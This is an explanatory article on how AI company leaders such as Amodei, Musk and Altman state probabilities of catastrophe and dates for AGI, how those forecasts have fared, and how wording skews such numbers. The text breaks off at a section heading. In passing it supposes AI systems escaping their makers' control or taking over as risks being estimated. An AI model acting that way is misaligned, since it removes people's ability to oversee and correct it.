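# What AI lab leaders' probability statements do to policy and markets

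## What have AI lab leaders said in numbers?

AI lab leaders are the founders and top executives of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Since 2023, several of them have made numerical forecasts about their own technology in interviews, conference talks and essays. Legislators and journalists repeat these forecasts, and investors have reason to follow them because they can now buy shares in some of the companies.

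AI lab leaders have put numbers on three kinds of claim. A catastrophe probability, or p(doom), is the chance someone gives that AI will lead to human extinction or a comparable disaster. An arrival date is the time by which someone expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, or superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all of it. Near-term forecasts about work and code cover quantities that people can measure within a few years, such as the share of a company's software that AI writes.

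### The speakers and their companies

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Amazon and Google are among its largest backers. Anthropic went public in November 2026, raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The price of $83 a share valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026).

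Sam Altman runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which still depended on private investors when Anthropic listed. OpenAI had filed confidentially for its own share sale in June 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Elon Musk founded xAI, the maker of the Grok models. His rocket company, SpaceX, took over xAI early in 2026 and raised $75 billion from the public that June, or $85.7 billion including the extra shares the banks sold under their contract. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, which Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns outright and funds from its own revenue. Sundar Pichai is chief executive of both Google and Alphabet.

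In July 2025, Anthropic co-founder Benjamin Mann put p(doom) between 0 and 10%, mostly below his colleague Amodei's range. In 2024, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and now head of the startup AMI Labs, put it below 0.01%.

### How the habit began

The term p(doom) comes from probability notation, in which P(A) means the probability of an event A. The programmer Tim Tyler was apparently the first to write it, in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a discussion site whose members were already worried about superintelligence. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, was asked for a probability of this kind on the same site in May 2011 and gave a range of 5 to 50%. For more than a decade the term remained shorthand, and partly a dark joke, among people who already shared the worry.

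That changed in 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, and in May the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google and began to warn publicly about AI. By July the business magazine *Fast Company* was explaining to readers how to calculate their own p(doom). In a large survey of AI researchers that year, the average probability given for human extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, within a century was 14.4%. The median was 5%, so a minority with very high estimates pulled the average up.

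Amodei's best-known range dates from that autumn. He most likely gave it on The Logan Bartlett Show's *EP 82* (2023), a long podcast interview of October 6 with a chapter on the probability of AI catastrophe. Eleven days later, *AI Kills Us All (with Daniel H. Wilson)* (2023), an episode of the technology podcast Newcomer, quoted the figure in its introduction. By 2025 interviewers routinely asked for the number. The podcaster Lex Fridman raised it with Pichai, and the news site Axios discussed their exchange in a column on AI risk, *Behind the Curtain: What if they're right?*. That September, Axios chief executive Jim VandeHei asked Amodei for his number on stage in Washington. Amodei gave one after saying "I really hate that term," according to Axios' *Amodei on AI*.

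### Twelve statements

The table lists catastrophe probabilities first, then arrival dates, then forecasts about work and code. Amodei has made claims of all three kinds. His arrival date and jobs forecast both appear in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Axios quoted at length in *Behind the Curtain: Anthropic's warning to the world*. He made a forecast about code in March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Musk gave his numbers in conversation. Musk Wiki, an unofficial site, reproduces some of them from a third-party transcript in *Joe Rogan #2281 (2025)*, and The Spectator quotes others in *Elon Musk's AI predictions should terrify us*.

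| Speaker and date | Claim | Time horizon | Condition or hedge | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, October 2023 | 10–25% that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" | None | None | Podcast interview, from Newcomer |
| Musk, October 2024 | 10–20% "that it goes bad" | None | "could be" | Investment conference in Riyadh, from The Spectator |
| Musk, February 2025 | "Only 20 percent chance of annihilation" | None | None | Joe Rogan's podcast, from Musk Wiki |
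| Musk, March 2025 | 10–20% that killer robots annihilate humanity | 5–10 years | None | Interview with Senator Ted Cruz, from The Spectator |
| Amodei, September 2025 | 25% that "things go really, really badly" | None | None | Axios AI+ DC Summit, from Axios |
| Altman, September 2024 | Superintelligence | "a few thousand days" | "possible"; may take longer | Altman's essay *The Intelligence Age* |
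| Musk, February 2025 | AI smarter than the smartest human, then smarter than all humans combined | 2026 or a couple of years; then 2029 or 2030 | "maybe"; "probably" | Joe Rogan's podcast, from Musk Wiki |
| Hassabis, March 2025 | AGI | 5–10 years | None | Press briefing in London |
| Pichai, June 2025 | AGI | "a bit longer" than 5 years | None | Column by Axios |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI "more capable than everyone" | 1–2 years | "may" | *The Adolescence of Technology*, from Axios |
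| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | 3–6 months | None | Council on Foreign Relations |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI disrupts 50% of entry-level white-collar jobs | 1–5 years | None | *The Adolescence of Technology*, from Axios |

### How wording changes the claim

Four of the five catastrophe probabilities in the table lack a time horizon, and the five describe at least three different events. The differences matter because a broad event is always at least as likely as any narrower event within it. Something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilization could mean human extinction or a collapse that leaves many survivors. "Things go really, really badly" is looser still, since it specifies no mechanism or threshold. Terrorists with AI-designed pathogens could cause it, as could a government that uses AI to make its rule permanent or a system that escapes its makers'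 control. A person who gives 25% to all of that together might give extinction 20% or 2% without contradiction.

Amodei's two figures, "10 to 25%" in 2023 and "25%" in 2025, therefore don't show that his estimate rose. The later figure is the top of the earlier range, and it refers to a vaguer event. In June 2026, the published summary of Bloomberg's *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), an interview with the journalist Emily Chang, gave the full range again, this time as a 10 to 25% chance of "civilizational collapse". The simplest explanation is that the wording has changed over three years but the estimate has hardly moved.

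In his Washington answer, Amodei also gave a 75% chance "that things go really, really well", which fewer people repeat. The two numbers add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a mixed or merely disappointing outcome. Amodei was probably dividing the future roughly into good and bad, since literally ruling out anything in between would be a strong and rather strange prediction. Musk makes the same division openly, and told Rogan that the result would be "either super awesome or super bad" with nothing in the middle.

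Journalists then changed the event again. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* described the 25% as the chance of a "society-ending disaster". The headline of Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* made it the chance that AI "could threaten job losses and security risks", a far milder event that most people would rate well above 25%. Some months earlier, Axios had made the event more severe, presenting the 2023 range as the chance that AI "wipes away our species". Readers of different reports would have come away with different beliefs about what Amodei thinks.

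Musk has put the probability between 10 and 20% both that AI "goes bad", with no date, and that robots annihilate humanity within five to ten years. Both estimates could be accurate only if nearly all the danger came from robots annihilating humanity before about 2035. More likely, Musk repeats one number from interview to interview and applies it to whatever the host has asked.

A person's estimate can depend heavily on which event they are asked about. In 2023, Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, put the chance of human extinction as a result of building powerful AI at about 20%. He also gave about 20% to an AI takeover, which partly overlaps with extinction, and about 50% to humanity somehow irreversibly messing up its future within ten years of building such AI. The press reported the 50% as the chance of "doom".

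A probability can also depend on a condition that is easy to miss. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, reached a figure of 20% in July 2023 from several inputs, including a 50% chance that AI would match human abilities within a decade and a more than 50% chance that, given such abilities, either the AI or its users would turn it against humanity on a large scale. Multiplying one half by one half gives 25%, close to the published figure. Had Bengio reported only the second input, the same beliefs would have produced a headline of "more than 50%". Some widely quoted figures are conditional in this way. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, assuming that AI comes to outperform humans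 at every task. Comparing such a figure with Musk's or Amodei's requires an estimate of how likely that assumption is.

Lab leaders' forecasts of arrival dates are hard to compare because their definitions differ, and some are hedged too heavily to test. Amodei forecasts "powerful AI", which he describes as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of systems, each more capable than a Nobel laureate, working without supervision. This is much more demanding than AGI as most people define it, so when Amodei says one to two years and Hassabis says five to ten, they disagree by even more than the dates suggest. Altman's "few thousand days" covers a wide range. Two thousand days from September 2024 end in March 2030, and four thousand end in the autumn of 2035. Altman also said only that this was possible, so a missed date would not prove his statement false. Amodei's forecast that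 AI would write 90% of code within six months is much easier to test, and its deadline has passed.

Amodei's forecast about jobs has also changed as it was repeated. Axios reported that AI could "wipe out" half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and Amodei later wrote, in January 2026, that it would "disrupt" half of them. Windows Central left out the words "entry-level". When asked in the Bloomberg interview whether the figure was still 50%, Amodei said that it had always been "an order of magnitude for how crazy things could be".

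### Degrees of belief

A catastrophe probability is a degree of belief, a statement of how strongly one person expects a catastrophe. Insurers can calculate how often houses burn down from records of past fires, but nobody has a comparable record of civilizations that built superintelligence, so the probability cannot be a measured frequency. Philosophers often explain degrees of belief through bets. Someone who sincerely believes an event has a 25% chance of happening should consider odds of three to one against it fair.

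Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a weather service announces a 30% chance of rain on a hundred days, and it rains on about thirty of them, the service is well calibrated.

Hinton told CNN that people who estimate such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling", a remark quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. In June 2024 he put the risk above 50% on his own impression alone, and at 10 to 20% after allowing for the views of people who disagree. Both are honest answers to the question "what is your p(doom)?", so an interviewer won't know which kind of estimate a guest is giving without asking.

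The numbers can also be imprecise. After Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explained that inside a lab, a figure of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. If so, the gap between one leader's 10% and another's 20% is far less informative than the gap between either figure and LeCun's 0.01%. Amodei also doesn't treat the number as settling what governments should do. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that much more significant action may one day be warranted, but that this would depend on stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than exists today.

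### Leaders who avoid numbers

Altman, Hassabis and Pichai have all given rough dates for AGI or superintelligence, but none has publicly given a percentage chance of catastrophe. Altman once called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", which Scher and colleagues cite as evidence that company heads share the worry. When asked about the odds in October 2025, Altman said only that they were big enough to take seriously. In September 2026, when extinction was in the headlines, he told Axios that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". Hassabis said only that the risk was above zero and deserved very careful research, in a podcast interview in February 2024.

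Pichai told Fridman that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high", but said he was optimistic because humanity becomes more likely to rally against the risk as it rises. If he is right, any fixed percentage would become outdated once enough people believed it, because their response would lower the risk.

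## How accurate have their dated forecasts been?

Anyone can check a dated forecast after its deadline if the speaker made clear what would happen. Before looking at the outcome, the checker should establish the exact wording and the deadline, and decide what evidence will count. Otherwise, the checker can too easily choose a reading that makes the speaker look right or wrong.

### Scoring a forecast

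The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

N is the number of forecasts, p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecaster to 1 for someone who is certain and wrong every time.

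Suppose an executive makes five claims, gives each an 80% chance, and sees two of them come true on time. Each success adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each failure adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, for a total of 2.00 and an average score of 0.40. Lower scores are better, and a person who knew nothing and answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Answering 40% every time, which matches how often the claims came true, would have scored 0.24. That is barely better than 0.25 because giving every claim the same probability doesn't show which ones are more likely to come true.

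Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. A miss at 60% scores 0.36, and a miss at 99% scores 0.98. The LessWrong writer jessicata, who collects and grades AI predictions every year, lists one of the few that anyone can score this way. In 2024, Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that during 2025 one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous math problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. None did, so McLau's forecast scored 0.36.

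Most lab leaders' statements use words such as "probably", "may" and "quite likely" instead of a number that could serve as p in the formula, so a scorer who translates the words into numbers is partly choosing the score. The penalty for a miss is 0.36 if "probably" means 60%, and 0.81 if it means 90%. Often the statements don't specify an event either. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that promises about AGI are nearly impossible to verify because they concern an undefined future, and that this vagueness helps to keep attention and investment flowing. The argument fits many statements about transforming civilization, but it fits the leaders' dated claims less well because several of those deadlines have now passed.

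Amodei has made one broad forecast with a date, a description and a probability. According to the Council on Foreign Relations transcript of March 2025, he expected the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in two, three or "maybe four years", with "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confidence. Assuming a probability of 75% and the latest date, March 2029, the forecast's Brier score will be about 0.06 if it comes true and 0.56 if it does not. To score it, somebody will have to decide in how many fields the models must match Nobel laureates.

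### Ninety percent of the code

Amodei's forecast about code, from the same evening, is the best available test case because Anthropic has since published figures to compare it with. Asked about jobs, Amodei said the world was not far from a point where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and added, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He said that within twelve months AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code", though programmers would still have to specify what they wanted, choose the overall design and judge whether it was secure.

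Amodei's window of three to six months from March 2025 meant June to September. The forecast was bold even for Anthropic alone. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude's share of the company's code was in the "low single digits" before it launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Amodei was therefore forecasting that Claude's share would rise to nearly all of the code in half a year.

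That had not happened across the industry by September. After the deadline, the technology news site The Information asked Claude to grade the forecast, and Claude gave it an F. Citing industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20 to 25% of the code that reached production, meaning the finished software people use. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had given a similar figure for his company. *The new CEO flex* (Goldman, 2025) reports that he put the share of Microsoft's code at 20 to 30% in May. Some kinds of programming were further along. One startup founder told The Information that 90% would not be surprising for the visible parts of websites and apps, if first drafts were counted.

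Amodei defended the prediction that autumn in an interview with Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce. He said that some people thought it was wrong, but that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether Claude was now writing 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said that it was on many teams, but "not uniformly". Journalists reported the "absolutely true" claim more than the qualification.

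The fullest examination of the claim is *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published in October 2025 by Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. It quotes the exchange with Benioff and also draws on private conversations with Anthropic employees. Redwood Research counted code that programmers merged into a shared codebase and excluded material that AI systems generate to train other AI systems. On that measure, it estimated that AI wrote roughly 50% of Anthropic's code, with a minority of teams near 90%. Counting all useful code, including scripts run once and thrown away, would bring the share closer to 90%. Few listeners would have had throwaway scripts in mind, and Redwood Research concluded that the forecast had probably failed even on a charitable reading.

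It is debatable whether "at Anthropic" is the charitable reading. A commenter on jessicata's list pointed out that AI might well write a larger share of the code at companies doing repetitive work, such as standard web applications, than at a lab writing something new. But Anthropic's engineers have easy access to their own product and good reason to use it. jessicata graded the forecast false.

The share of code written by AI kept rising. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, said that AI had written all of his code for more than two months (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*). By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged. Anthropic explained in a footnote that its leaders had been saying "90% or more" because they were including scripts and experimental code. It called the 80% figure conservative,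 partly because other automatic tools, not people, wrote some of the remaining lines.

In October 2026 Anthropic filed a prospectus with the US securities regulator, as companies must before selling shares to the public. In it, Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Montoro noted in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) that the prospectus does not define a contribution. A contribution could be a single line, an edit or a whole set of changes. Anthropic repeated the figure in an amended filing a few days later, according to Europa Press's *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026).

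For Anthropic alone, Amodei's forecast came true, but late. If AI's share of merged code passed 90% between May and September 2026, that was 14 to 18 months after he made the forecast and 8 to 12 months after the last date it allowed. Redwood Research, which thought Amodei far too optimistic, had guessed 9 to 15 months. That guess was either about right or slightly too optimistic, depending on how one counts the lines that no person typed.

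The error in scope is more serious. Amodei said "the code" in a conversation about AI's effect on jobs in general, but the filing covers one company, which describes itself as among the heaviest users of its own technology. A figure from that company can't support a claim about programming everywhere. The seldom-quoted part of the forecast has held up well, though. Anthropic reports that its engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of typing code, roughly the division of labor Amodei described.

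AI writing 90% of the code does not mean that engineers get ten times as much done. Redwood Research guessed in 2025 that reaching 90% would less than double their productivity, since AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of little value. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. In the spring, when the multiple was eight, Anthropic said that figure almost certainly overstated the real gain. In a March survey of 130 of its research staff, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much.

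### The wider record

The table shows dated claims by five lab leaders and two of their companies, in order of deadline, with each claim's status on December 5, 2026. Most of the wording comes from jessicata's list.

| Speaker | Claim | Made | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 90% of code | March 2025 | September 2025 | False on time; true at Anthropic a year later |
| Musk | AI "probably" smarter than any single human | 2024 | End of 2025 | Mostly false |
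| Amodei | "Human-level" AI in two to three years | August 2023 | August 2026 | Depends on the definition |
| OpenAI | AI capable of "very small discoveries" | 2025 | End of 2026 | True, and far too cautious |
| Musk | Superintelligence in 2025, or 2026 "for sure" | 2025 | End of 2026 | Almost certainly false |
| Anthropic | "Powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027 | 2025 | Early 2027 | Open |
| Amodei | AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks in 2–3 years | January 2025 | January 2028 | Open |
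| Legg | 50% chance of AGI | About 2011, repeated since | 2028 | Open |
| Altman | AGI "probably" in this presidential term | 2025 | January 2029 | Open |
| Hassabis | AI that invents its own scientific hypotheses, in 3–5 years | January 2025 | January 2030 | Open |
| Altman | AI capable of novel scientific discovery in the second half of the decade | 2025 | 2030 | True early, at least in mathematics |

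Musk's claims have the worst record here. jessicata called his claim about 2025 "mostly false", but noted that AI is far better at some things than others, which makes it hard to compare with a whole person. His claim about 2026 is harder to defend, because he defined superintelligence as "smarter than any human at anything". AI now beats nearly everyone at some kinds of mathematics, but "anything" includes deciding what is worth doing. In a test Anthropic described this year, models proposed the next step at 127 moments in real research sessions where the researcher had already chosen well. A judging model rated the AI's suggestion better than the researcher's choice only about 20% of the time. Models have improved since then, but Musk's deadline is less than four weeks away.

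OpenAI made the opposite mistake, forecasting significant discoveries by AI about two years too late. In 2025 the company expected AI to be capable of very small discoveries in 2026, and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. In May 2026 one of its models disproved a conjecture about distances between points that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). In October OpenAI posted manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematical problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

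Hassabis's benchmark is still open because he asked for a system that could come up with a new Riemann hypothesis, which is a different skill from proving the existing one. A careless scorer could easily have marked the forecast as fulfilled in November.

Some of the more accurate forecasts came from people below the companies' top leadership. In 2025 Julian Schrittwieser, a senior researcher at Anthropic, predicted that models would be able to work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. By spring 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could manage tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours, according to Anthropic. The model succeeds at tasks of that length about half the time, so an employer might not consider this a full day's work, but people in the field generally use this measure.

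Amodei also said at the Council on Foreign Relations that around 2019 he had predicted that within five years models would earn billions of dollars and help people write code. Both happened. But a prediction that the forecaster recounts after it has come true deserves less credit than one recorded beforehand, because nobody can see which other predictions the forecaster made at the time and forgot.

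Legg's forecast is unusual in having a probability attached, a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. Its Brier score will therefore be 0.25 whether or not AGI arrives by then. The forecast is interesting because Legg settled on 2028 when most people in the field thought AGI was many decades away or didn't think about it at all, and he has kept to that date since.

### Do the dates recede?

Forecasters have a long history of putting AI's arrival the same number of years away, even as time passes. In 1960 Herbert Simon, a pioneer of the field, wrote that within 20 years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. A simple test for this pattern is whether a forecaster's target date moves back a year for every year that passes.

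In both August 2023 and January 2025, Amodei forecast a milestone in two to three years, but the milestones were different. In 2023, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a model would seem like a generally well-educated person over an hour or so of conversation, which put the target between August 2025 and August 2026. In 2025, he described AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks, which put the target between January 2027 and January 2028. The target window thus moved back 17 months in 17 months. Chatbots have arguably met the earlier description on time, so the shift partly reflects a change in the meaning of "human-level".

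The date then stopped moving. In January 2026 Amodei gave one to two years, which again ends in January 2028. His horizon had shortened by a year in a year, as it should if he means a particular date. Anthropic's corporate forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 looks harder to meet. Europa Press reported that in its amended prospectus in November 2026, the company said people still led the development of its models, although it might "imminently" reach its own threshold for dramatically faster progress. Redwood Research worried in 2025 that Anthropic would be slow to admit it if the early-2027 date proved wrong, and it is too early to tell whether that worry was fair.

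Musk has pushed his forecast dates back. In 2024 he said AI would probably surpass any single human by the end of 2025. About a year later, in 2025, he said it would do so by the end of 2026 at the latest, and his confidence had risen from "probably" to "for sure."

The others show no such pattern. Altman said in late 2023 that AGI might come in four or five years, and his 2025 forecast, which runs to January 2029, gives nearly the same date. Hassabis has moved in both directions, from perhaps ten years in autumn 2024 to three to five in January 2025 and back to five to ten that March, probably because the question kept changing. Legg's forecast has not changed. It is therefore fair to criticize Musk, and partly fair to criticize Amodei, for pushing dates back. This may be one reason to adjust a speaker's next date, but the pattern does not hold for AI company leaders in general.

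### How outsiders have done

People who forecast AI without running a company that sells it offer a comparison for lab leaders. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has the closest thing to a professional track record. Since 2018, each edition has ended with predictions for the coming year. *The Calls We Got Right*, the report's assessment of its own predictions, grades 33 of 69 as true, 13 as partly true and 23 as failed. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partly true ones.

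Some of the successful predictions were difficult to make. In 2024 the report predicted that a freely available model would overtake OpenAI's o1 on tests of reasoning, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released one within about three months. But the predictions carry no probabilities, so nobody can compute a Brier score for them, and whether a 48% success rate is impressive depends on how surprising the predictions were. The report does publish all 78 of its predictions, including the misses, and no lab leader has done anything similar.

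The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, has run a more rigorous comparison. Between June and October 2022, it brought together 169 people, including specialists and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests), to answer 172 questions about long-term risks. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 were known, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both clearly beat educated members of the public. In its summary of *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute also reported that both groups had underestimated AI progress.

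The most striking miss was on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6%. In July 2025 both OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that OpenAI's model worked through two exams of four and a half hours each without tools or internet access. On this one question the superforecasters' Brier score was about 0.95 and the specialists' about 0.84. The worst possible score is 1, which a forecaster gets by being completely certain and wrong.

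Outsiders who forecast later came far closer. In August 2024 the forecasting site Metaculus opened the question *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* (2024). The median answer was December 2025, with the middle half of the forecast running from June 2025 to September 2026. The OpenAI model that reached gold was experimental and not yet public, so the question concerned a slightly later event, but the 21 forecasters had the timing nearly right. They also had two more years of evidence, including ChatGPT, which did not exist when the tournament began. Comparing a one-year forecast with a three-year forecast is weak evidence of who forecasts better.

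Over longer horizons, outsiders' dates have moved toward those of the lab leaders. In a large 2022 survey, AI researchers' combined answers gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. A year later the date was 2047. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of AGI at 1% by 2030 and 21% by 2050. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a spring 2026 poll about AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every occupation that is mainly not physical. Assuming such AI arrives this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The shift is large, but it can't be measured precisely because the definitions differ.

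Those medians are still some 20 years later than the dates Amodei and Altman give. Most of the year's great mathematical results came after the panel had answered, and the same people would probably give different dates today. Forecasters who missed the Olympiad result by so much have some reason to think they are underestimating AI again. But the milestone covers every desk job, and mathematical proofs are unusual in that a computer can check them line by line. It may take years to find out whether a merger or a course of therapy was a good idea. Success in mathematics is good evidence that AI can reason, but much weaker evidence that it will soon outdo a strong professional in all the other occupations.

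So far, lab leaders have tended to predict developments too early, while outsiders have tended to predict them too late. On the narrow questions that have been resolved, the leaders' best-known wrong forecasts missed by about a year, while superforecasters considered one development extremely unlikely that happened three years later.

### What the scorecards leave out

Even that comparison rests on a skewed sample of forecasts. jessicata found that most of the graded predictions about 2025 had overestimated AI, but warned that the people who make notable predictions about the near future are the ones who expect impressive things from it. Journalists add to the skew by covering executives' failed predictions rather than modest forecasts that came true. OpenAI's sentence about "very small discoveries" was wrong by a wide margin, yet it attracted far less attention than Amodei's 90% figure.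 The leaders skew the sample in the other direction when they remind interviewers of what they got right.

Grading forecasts can also discourage leaders from making specific ones, because a vague claim, such as that AI will be "transformative", can't be marked wrong. Redwood Research worried that its criticism of Amodei would have this effect, and it made a point of praising executives for making any specific predictions.

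The sample is also very small. Of the 11 claims in the table, only about half have any kind of verdict, and none of those came with a probability. If the executive in the earlier example, who had two successes out of five, were well calibrated at 80%, bad luck alone would produce a result that poor or worse about 6% of the time. With several executives and many possible sets of five claims to choose from, a critic could expect to find at least one such streak even if all the forecasters were well calibrated, and an admirer could find a lucky streak the same way.

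That calculation also wrongly assumes that the claims are independent. Nearly all of them depend on how fast AI improves in general. If progress had stalled in 2025, Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Musk would all have been wrong together, and the superforecasters of 2022 would have looked right.

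## Can a stated probability of catastrophe be checked?

A forecast about code can be checked after its deadline by looking at the code. But a 25% chance of catastrophe rules nothing out, so the speaker can claim to have been right whether or not one happens. Measuring calibration takes many forecasts, but an AI catastrophe that ends or cripples civilization will happen at most once, and a Brier score for a single forecast mostly reflects luck.

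The score would also favor low forecasts. Suppose the event is human extinction by 2100. If it happens, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. If it doesn't, a forecast of 25% scores 0.0625 and a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001, and lower scores are better. So whenever anyone is able to compare the two, the 1% forecast will have the better score, however large the risk really was. Survivors could score a forecast of a lesser catastrophe, but only if the speaker had set a deadline, and most lab leaders haven't.

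The scorers would also have to agree on what counts as a catastrophe. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's population but allows recovery, and existential when humanity can never recover its potential. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a study of 272 specialists, used a much lower threshold of a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or intangible harm on a similar scale. By that definition, the specialists put the chance of catastrophe within five years above 10% for each of 18 kinds of AI risk. Someone could accept that result and still put the chance of extinction far below 1%.

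Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research made forecasting tournaments famous, shares these doubts. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) describe tournaments as "misaligned" with the goal of producing useful forecasts of extinction, because feedback comes slowly and good proxies for the final outcome are hard to find. Others can therefore test a speaker's probabilities only indirectly, by checking whether they are consistent with one another, how they compare with other people's, how they change over time, and whether the view of AI behind them has correctly predicted nearer events.

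### Do the numbers fit together?

Stated probabilities can be checked against each other even when nobody can observe the event. Suppose an executive gives a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 and, in another interview, an 8% chance that AI escapes human control and causes extinction by 2050. The first estimate covers every case counted in the second, so the two can't both be right.

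A pair of bets shows the mistake. At those odds, the executive should be willing to sell, for $5, a ticket that pays $100 if AI causes extinction by 2100, and to buy, for $8, one that pays $100 if the narrower event happens. Assuming the bets could be settled, the executive loses $3 if there is no extinction, $3 if the narrower event happens, because the two payouts cancel, and $103 if extinction comes some other way.

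The total also has an upper limit. If the executive names three routes to catastrophe, with chances of 8%, 5% and 4%, and says there are no others, the total must lie between 8% and 17%. It is 8% if the two less likely catastrophes happen only alongside the most likely one, and 17% if no two can happen together.

Researchers' answers to survey questions about AI catastrophe break these rules. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and gave random groups different versions of a question about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Asked how likely future AI advances were to cause this, 1,321 researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A second group of 655, whose version added "within the next 100 years", gave a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%.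 A third group of 661, whose version named humans' inability to control advanced AI as the cause, gave a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%. These figures are higher than the first group's, although loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction and so can't be more likely than all of them together.

Each researcher saw only one version of the question, so no individual was inconsistent. But the groups were assigned at random, and chance alone would produce a gap as wide as the one between 16.2% and 19.4% less than 1% of the time. The 2022 survey had found the same pattern. Naming a mechanism probably makes a disaster easier to picture, and so makes it seem more likely.

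The format of the answer matters too. Every researcher also divided 100% among five possible long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, of AI that outperforms people at every task. The mean for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 9%. This question covered a broader event than the others and told people to assume the AI would exist, so the answers should have been higher. Having to assign probabilities to good outcomes as well seems to have lowered them.

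Members of the public are far more sensitive to wording. In the peer-reviewed version of the survey, published in October 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. The graduates gave a median of 5% when asked for a percentage. When asked for odds in the form "1 in X" and given some examples of unlikely events for comparison, they gave about 1 in 15 million, which is nearly a million times lower.

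An interviewer's improvised question is worded much less carefully than any of these. Wording alone can double the answer specialists give, so the difference between one leader's 10% and another's 20% may come from how each was asked.

### Do other people's numbers agree?

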